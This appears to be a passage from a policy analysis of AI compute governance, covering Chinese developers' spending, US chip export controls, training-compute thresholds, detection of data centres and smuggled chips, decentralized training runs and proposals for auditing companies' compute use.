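These companies are spending heavily for their size, according to their financial accounts. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. MiniMax spent about $297 million in the same period, for which its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of $116.6 million. Z.ai's research spending grew by 45% in 2025, partly because it was paying more to rent computing power, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending*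 (2026).

Those totals include salaries, so they are only a rough guide to compute, and they don't distinguish final runs from experiments. Chip ownership is no better a guide. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports from the companies' prospectuses that MiniMax had no training clusters of its own when the two went public in January 2026, and that Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers.

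### How many chips the controls let through

The export controls are a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group and not another without a researcher arranging it. The US first cut China off from the best AI chips in October 2022 (Gordon, 2026, *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*) and has changed the rules several times since.

| Date | Change | Source |
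|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that had met the earlier rules | Blablová and Rahman |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will get those licences | Blablová and Rahman |
| Late 2025 | The US approves sales of the stronger H200, and Beijing reportedly urges some companies to pause their purchases | eWeek |

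For the first few years, the controls reduced the quality of the chips China could get more than the number. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly weakened versions, while Huawei made 200,000. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of the best chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made more than 2 million processor dies that reached Huawei through shell companies. DeepSeek's surprising success in January 2025 therefore showed that a developer could do well with restricted chips, but not that it could do as well without foreign ones.

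China's production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 rule took effect. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half will use slower memory that suits only some kinds of work. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide, which Epoch considers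 implausible, the figure would be about 11%.

The compute available to Chinese and American developers differs by less than this comparison suggests. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, and Chinese developers also use other domestic chips, Nvidia chips they already own and rented chips abroad. Graylin and colleagues heard that the most advanced Chinese training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies access through offshore partners. Nobody has published a reliable count of that compute. The job advertisements that Wu and colleagues collected did not mention foreign cloud services.

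A tenth of Huawei's 2026 chip output, used for training for a year, could do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for eight runs of 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that the chips run at 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for a run on about 6,000 chips. China divides its chips among dozens of developers, and few of them could assemble that many. But even very tight export controls leave a determined government with enough compute for runs of a size that has recently advanced the frontier, so a chip shortage can't be relied on to prevent dangerous training runs entirely.

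### A large shortage and a short lag

If two developers use equally good methods and each increases its effective compute g-fold a year, the ratio between their compute predicts how far behind the smaller one will be.

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Lag if g is 24 | Lag if g is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.7 months | 15.4 months |
| 20 times (DeepSeek's reported estimate) | 11.3 months | 20.1 months |
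| 100 times | 17.4 months | 30.8 months |

Most measured lags are two to ten months, shorter than Lin's estimate of the compute gap would predict. The 12 to 18 months in the DeepSeek minutes fits the table well. However, AISI found that on short cyber tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model only five months older. Liang may have been thinking of models that American companies had not released, or of abilities that those tests don't cover.

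Part of the mismatch arises because Lin compared companies' total compute, while the formula needs the compute used to train particular models. The gap between individual models may be much smaller, at most about 17-fold for Kimi K2.5 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models, because followers can skip many experiments and save their chips for the final training run. Chinese companies can therefore be severely short of chips and still train models only a few months behind.

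Kimi K3 came close to the best American models almost four years after the controls began, which could suggest that the controls failed. Gordon reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model that good for at least another six months. Lin and Gordon both suggest that the shortage may even have helped companies by forcing them to become efficient.

But the same lag is also consistent with controls that worked. If they cut a company's training compute to a third of what it would have been, the formula gives a delay of about four months with g at 24, or seven months with g at 6. With g at 24, a company that is now four months behind would have drawn level without the controls. Measuring the lag can't rule this out, because the controls' effect depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them.

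Money would have limited some of these developers even without export controls. At Epoch's rough price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300 chip, Z.ai's whole research budget for the first half of 2026 would have bought about 8,000, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Renting chips would have given it more compute, but still far less than OpenAI has. DeepSeek, by contrast, raised about $7.4 billion in May, enough for about 185,000 B300s before the cost of networking and buildings, so the controls probably do restrict it.

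According to the minutes, Liang said that even all of this money would not let DeepSeek train a model with 800 billion active parameters, the size Liang attributed to the largest American models. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's prices. Training such a model on 35 trillion tokens, the amount Meituan used for LongCat, would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 55,000 H100s for three months. At the H100's original price of $44,000, those chips would cost $2.4 billion, a third of what DeepSeek had raised. Liang may have been counting experiments and more training data, or the higher cost of the chips DeepSeek can get. In the latter case, the apparent shortage of money is partly an effect of the export controls.

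Graylin, who spoke to Chinese developers in Shanghai, takes a position between these readings. Graylin thinks the controls do hamper companies, which have not fully avoided their effects at the frontier, but that each further restriction now achieves less because the industry has reorganised around the shortage. That seems fair for the years up to 2026, but the next few years may be different because Huawei is only now running out of foreign memory.

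### Developers with plenty of chips

Some of the companies with the most chips don't build the best models, which counts against the claim, attributed to Liang, that compute explains everything. Meta owned hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the Llama 4 models trailed both the leading closed models and DeepSeek's best open ones. Lambert repeats a widespread rumour that the Llama organisation collapsed because of internal politics, as researchers fought to get their own ideas into the final model. The rumour is weak evidence, but internal politics can waste a lot of compute. Lambert found that researchers in Chinese laboratories were more willing to do unglamorous work for the sake of the model.

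xAI is another example. Its Grok 4 fell behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index within about a month of its release, although Epoch's speculative estimates give Grok 4 several times as much training compute.

These companies show that a large supply of chips is not sufficient, but they don't show that a small supply is enough, because the companies ahead of them also have enormous amounts of compute. Kimi K3 comes closest to being an exception. Gordon notes that one independent ranking, by Arena, placed it first at its launch, but it was far behind the leading American models at building software exploits. Meta and Amazon also need chips for their other businesses, so they may own far more than their AI researchers have access to.

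The reply from compute rests on two assumptions, that a developer with enough chips can train a frontier model and that a developer without them cannot. Meta's and xAI's results are still a problem for it, because the first assumption is evidently unreliable. That makes the world somewhat safer than the number of large clusters suggests, but governments can't rely on this, because a badly managed company may improve.

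### Talent, data and methods

Chinese developers hire people with much less experience than American ones do. Wu and colleagues found that American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese companies for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only advertisements that state a number. This may reflect hiring customs more than a shortage of experts, since the Chinese government encourages companies to recruit new graduates. Lambert found that many core contributors to Chinese models were students, and thought they adapted quickly because they were not attached to older methods. Liang reportedly expects any shortage of AI talent to pass within two or three years.

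At the Beijing summit, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, described a different weakness. Yao said Chinese teams are confident of reproducing a method within months once somebody has proved it works, but are much less willing to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. If Yao is right, Chinese companies would have trouble advancing without American leaders to follow, however many chips they had.

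Data may now be a bigger obstacle than chips or people. In the translated part of the transcript, Liang says that the gap in post-training lies mainly in high-quality data, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling it. He contradicts himself on the reason for the gap, saying in one answer that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert labelling as American companies, and in another that the bottleneck is time rather than money or chips. Neither answer fits well with the claim that computing power explains every difference.

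Lambert's visits support the point about data. American companies reportedly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Chinese developers told Lambert that the environments they could buy in China were poor, so their researchers often built their own.

Comparing two of Z.ai's models comes close to an experiment on this. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the difference between them to one month of larger-scale post-training. On Z.ai's own test of real programming work, GLM-5.3 completed more than 1.5 times as many tasks as GLM-5.2. Z.ai calls the speed of building environments "the new bottleneck". But it increased the number of practice tasks and the amount of reinforcement learning together, so the result doesn't show how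 much either would have achieved alone. Z.ai also expects the base model to set the eventual limit, and is training a larger one.

Compute and data are partly interchangeable. Z.ai uses compute to produce training data by having one model write problems and solutions and another check them. A company with too few chips for this can hire people to write the problems or copy a stronger model's answers. Either alternative would make the effect of the chip shortage look smaller in a comparison of countries.

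### What the controls changed at the same time

The effect of US chip controls is hard to isolate because, while they were in force, Chinese developers were also publishing their methods and building on each other's open models. American agencies say the distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, shortly before the restrictions on memory. In a comparison on 17 benchmarks, Chinese developers' lag behind American companies was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. That pattern could mean that the controls took a few years to have an effect, but it could also result from American companies' much larger spending on reinforcement learning.

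There is no good comparison group either, because no Chinese developer can buy chips freely. Meta and Amazon can, but they differ from Moonshot in staff, incentives and almost everything else. Smuggling and offshore rental also make it uncertain how much compute the controls removed.

Export controls also reduce a company's total supply of chips but let it choose what to give up. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, which suggests they are protecting those runs at the expense of other work. A limit on the size of training runs would instead leave companies free to experiment but forbid the large runs. This difference matters for tiered openness because it makes Chinese developers' success under export controls poor evidence of how well they would cope with such a limit.

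## Whether the training runs that remain can be watched

Export controls restrict who can buy chips. A cap on training runs is harder to enforce because it also requires knowing what the chips are doing. Outsiders can't count the operations in a data centre, but they can observe its buildings, electricity use and purchases, so it helps to express compute in those terms.

### What a run of a given size looks like

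Assume that an Nvidia H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Then:

chips needed = total FLOP / (4 × 10^14 × length of the run in seconds)

A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power for the servers | Power for the whole site | Cost of buying the chips | Cost of the run |
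|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.04 MW | 0.05–0.06 MW | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.5–0.6 MW | $9 million | $1 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | 5–6 MW | $90 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 38 MW | 52–60 MW | $900 million | $100 million |

The power figures start from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. The overheads in Epoch AI's *Methodology* add 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and the rest of the building. The *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prices 16 H100s at roughly $500,000. The last column scales up the estimate in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

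The last column fits one known case. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch estimates that training the model took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $33 million at the table's rate.

The chip counts are uncertain because they depend on how long a run lasts and how fast each chip works. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, which implies about 10^15 useful operations a second from each chip. At the slower speed assumed here, the same 16 chips would take five years. If MIRI's speed is right, every chip count in the table should be divided by 2.5.

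Newer chips also need less power for the same work. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. At that efficiency, the computing equipment for a 10^26 run would draw about 25 MW, compared with 43 MW on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a run of fixed size gets harder to spot from its electricity use.

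A training site is harder to spot when many other places look similar. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to detect AI hardware, cites an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW, and the survey finds nothing in its power use that would let an outside observer identify it. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw a lot of power around the clock.

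A site would pass 10 MW with about 5,000 H100s, enough for a run of nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. So the list of candidates grows from perhaps a thousand to many thousands at a run size between the two legal thresholds. This roughly agrees with Scher and colleagues, who think inspectors could probably find 10,000 chips but are unsure about 1,000. All these limits assume that developers aren't trying to hide, and concealment would make detection harder at any size.

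### Which models the thresholds catch

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 and require monitoring of any above 10^22. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for the US government that would apply above 10^25, but only to large companies.

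| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Closed models above it | Open models above it | Strong models below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 | None listed here |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The same four | Largest Llama 3, almost certainly Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25, large companies only | The same four | Largest Llama 3 | The same as for the EU |
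| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Grok 4, perhaps Claude Fable 5 | None known | GPT-5, most Claude models from 2026, Kimi K2.5 |

Most of these placements rest on outside estimates. Nobody has published a training compute figure for Kimi K3, but Cunningham estimated that a run of its size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips about five days. At the speed of an H100, that many chips would perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. A GB300 is more than twice as fast, so the estimate puts K3 above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* treats Grok 4 as the largest training run up to that time, although the MIT researchers' very uncertain estimate for GPT-4.5 would make that model's run larger.

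The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute separated the leading closed models from the leading open ones fairly well until early 2026. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch capable models, because Kimi K2.5, an open model, nearly matched GPT-5 with 58% of the threshold compute. The threshold will also cover many more models. About 30 had passed it by 2025, according to MIRI's summary, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

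Training runs that reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP are easier to detect, but the threshold covers very few models. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that it could miss strong models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its threshold a starting point. McCandlish expects lowering it to 10^25 FLOP to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains efficiently.

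Anthropic's own proposal would miss some trailing developers. A company would be covered only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. At their rates of spending and earning in the first half of 2026, neither Z.ai nor MiniMax would be covered, whatever they trained. This spares small companies from rules designed for large ones, but the argument that compute still limits who can build dangerous AI is about what smaller developers can do. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually be needed.

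MIRI's cap would cover nearly every strong model, open or closed, but it depends on monitoring very small clusters. Three H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 100 days. People could keep using existing models such as Kimi K2.5 and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Cursor's further training of K2.5 took about 170 times that much, so the limit would prevent anyone from repeating it, but enforcing the limit would require detecting as few as 29 H100s running for 100 days.

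MIRI would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which is about the size of one at a well-funded university lab, but admits that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably. It set the cap low anyway, partly because models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. One reader of MIRI's post objected that a plan should start from what authorities can enforce. The reader argued that if 27 hours on a single H100 were enough to build superintelligence, a sensible plan would not depend on preventing it.

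MIRI's treaty, however, would have inspectors track new chips from the factory and move existing clusters of more than 16 H100s into monitored buildings, so it would not rely mainly on finding clusters from outside. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, which would make new chips easier to track. This approach could work for clusters far too small to see from a satellite, provided that inspectors can account for nearly all the chips.

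### How many chips anyone can account for

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, permits and satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has extensive cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible from above. Epoch estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then works out how many chips that power could run.

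Epoch's estimates are fairly accurate for sites it has studied closely. It thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some have been badly wrong, though. For example, its first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an impossible 1.5 GW because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the database, which now has 96 sites, covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. When Epoch AI launched the database, it described a version with 13 American sites that covered about 15%.

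The 46% is better read as what determined outsiders can find without anyone's cooperation. The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch is a small organisation that works mostly from public sources, concentrates on large American sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A government could ask the owners, and there aren't many of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

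For this debate, the size of the sites that Epoch misses matters more than the percentage. Epoch warns that many data centres are below 100 MW and that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. A 10^26 run on H100s needs at most 60 MW, so Epoch's public methods could miss a site large enough for a run at California's threshold. Scher and colleagues, however, expect inspectors to find a cluster of that size. Intelligence agencies have better images and can recruit informants, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists whistleblowers and interviews as sources.

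Satellite images are useful even when a site is publicly known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by companies and officials. The construction visible in the images did not match the announcements, so a monitoring system that relied on companies' statements would have had the dates wrong.

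Chip smuggling is a harder test, because the US government has been trying to stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock, and enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these cases, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public, and its central guess is a quarter.

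Chinese companies may be using smuggled chips openly rather than in secret data centres, since selling such chips is legal inside China. But the estimate shows that an exporting government can lose track of several hundred thousand chips while trying to control them. A treaty that included China should do better because it would have inspectors on the Chinese side too, but they would first have to find the chips already there.

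Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is happening inside it. Colossus 2, one of the best-known AI sites in the world, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three days, and from outside those days would probably look much like any others. Epoch says that even after a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes can't tell who is using the chips, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret.

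### Runs spread over the internet

Inspecting buildings works only if large training runs happen in large buildings. Several projects train models on chips in many places, connected by the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest such runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models.

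In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, 2026) described a training run that anyone could join. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half of MIRI's cap. That is no higher than the top of the range Epoch gave in December, so growth may have slowed. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a later project with more parameters, but calls it an early pretraining run and reports about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

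Epoch concludes that these projects are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. Spreading a run across many machines also wastes some compute. Extrapolating from small tests, Epoch suggests that a run on 10,000 separate machines might need six times as many operations for the same result.

But the frontier is the wrong comparison if a capability can be dangerous well below it. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed at which it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the amount used for GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. If training runs over the internet went back to growing 20-fold a year, they would get from Covenant-72B's level to 10^25 FLOP in about a year and to 10^26 in under two. Epoch expects that they have room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, and at the low end of that range they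 would stop near 10^25 FLOP.

So far these projects have been easy to notice because they recruit participants in public and publish their results. A government would know about such a run but would have no single building to inspect. This is already close to being a practical problem for a treaty with a cap of 10^24, but a distant one for SB 53.

### The argument over Plan A

In December 2026, Kaplan's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train started an argument about "AI 2040: Plan A", a well-known proposal that depends on monitoring chips. In this scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the US and China agree to develop AI slowly and check on each other. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and a secret project using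 smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared projects.

Plan A would make new training methods public. backslashN, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, understood this to be safe because every cluster large enough to use those methods would be monitored. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters might already be, or soon become, large enough to be dangerous.

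Another contributor, 2001zhaozhao, concluded from the news that secret projects are easier than Plan A had assumed, so the pause could not last as long. The news was that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better methods seem easier to find. Under Plan A, a secret project would get those methods without having to develop them.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that matching Claude Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov also guesses that a larger training run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would take about 430,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the capabilities that Plan A is meant to control first appear in models of that size, small secret clusters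 are much less of a worry.

How much the disclosure damages Plan A also depends on the kind of danger. In the scenario, a secret project in 2029 has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them doing AI research. The secret project could complete a 10^26 run in six days. The plan therefore relied on the declared projects staying far ahead with 200 times as much compute, rather than on such a run being impossible in secret, and Anthropic's figures don't change that ratio.

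They do change how soon a secret project could reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide someone through making a weapon. A project could reach that level even if it were 200 times smaller than the leaders. 2001zhaozhao has the stronger argument on this point, although the disclosure may exaggerate the problem. Anthropic's models could be cheap to train because of methods it keeps private, which a secret project would need to obtain. Plan A would share those methods, so the concern is more serious for Plan A than for a rule that let companies keep them private.

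Nesov's reply is also reassuring only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 to 16 each year, then in 15 months to three years 1,000 H100s will be enough for a run that takes 29,000 today.

A model that can produce working cyberattacks may already have been trained with less compute than California's threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Z.ai hasn't said how much compute it used to train the model, but Epoch's estimate for the company's earlier GLM-4.7 is equivalent to running about 1,300 H100s for 100 days. Five times that much compute would still be well under the threshold.

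The remaining 1% of compute in Plan A is also larger than it sounds. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, 1% was about 220,000, enough for seven simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of that compute is presumably in small clusters with many different owners, and no single developer could easily use it all. But a 1% limit is loose when the runs in question have become so small.

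### Auditing all of a company's compute

Some proposals avoid having to choose a run size by checking everything a company does with its chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how much compute goes to research, to safety work and to customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no other chips.

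*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and the company would publish the totals. In an invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers, 4% to check for misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% sits idle.

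Once the totals are trustworthy, a government could cap the share used for improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to set up something more lasting.

An audit of this kind would record one run of 10^26 FLOP as about 69 million H100-hours of work on capabilities, and it would record a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each as the same total. SB 53's threshold could apply only to the large run, although the experiments may contribute more to the company's next model.

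Lifland argues that this difference matters because delaying only large runs lets research continue. Better methods would accumulate and produce a burst of progress once the runs resumed, or reach China and other developers in the meantime through theft or ordinary spread. For the reply from compute, this would mean that the training run a trailing developer needs keeps getting smaller while the leaders wait. Capping all capabilities work would also slow the research that makes that run smaller.

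Dangerous runs would still be possible under the cap. A company with as many chips as Colossus 2 could use 15% of them for nearly six runs of 10^26 FLOP every 100 days, if it did no other research. The categories are also hard to define. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline, and they would count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. A company would have reason to argue that its favourite projects belong in another category.

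Audits work best on companies that governments already know about, which have large data centres, thousands of employees and a reputation to protect. Checking that such a company has no undeclared chips is difficult for the same reasons as finding a secret cluster. Lifland, Larsen and Dean propose audits for AI companies, which would do little about an unknown group that downloads an open model and trains it further on 29 rented chips.
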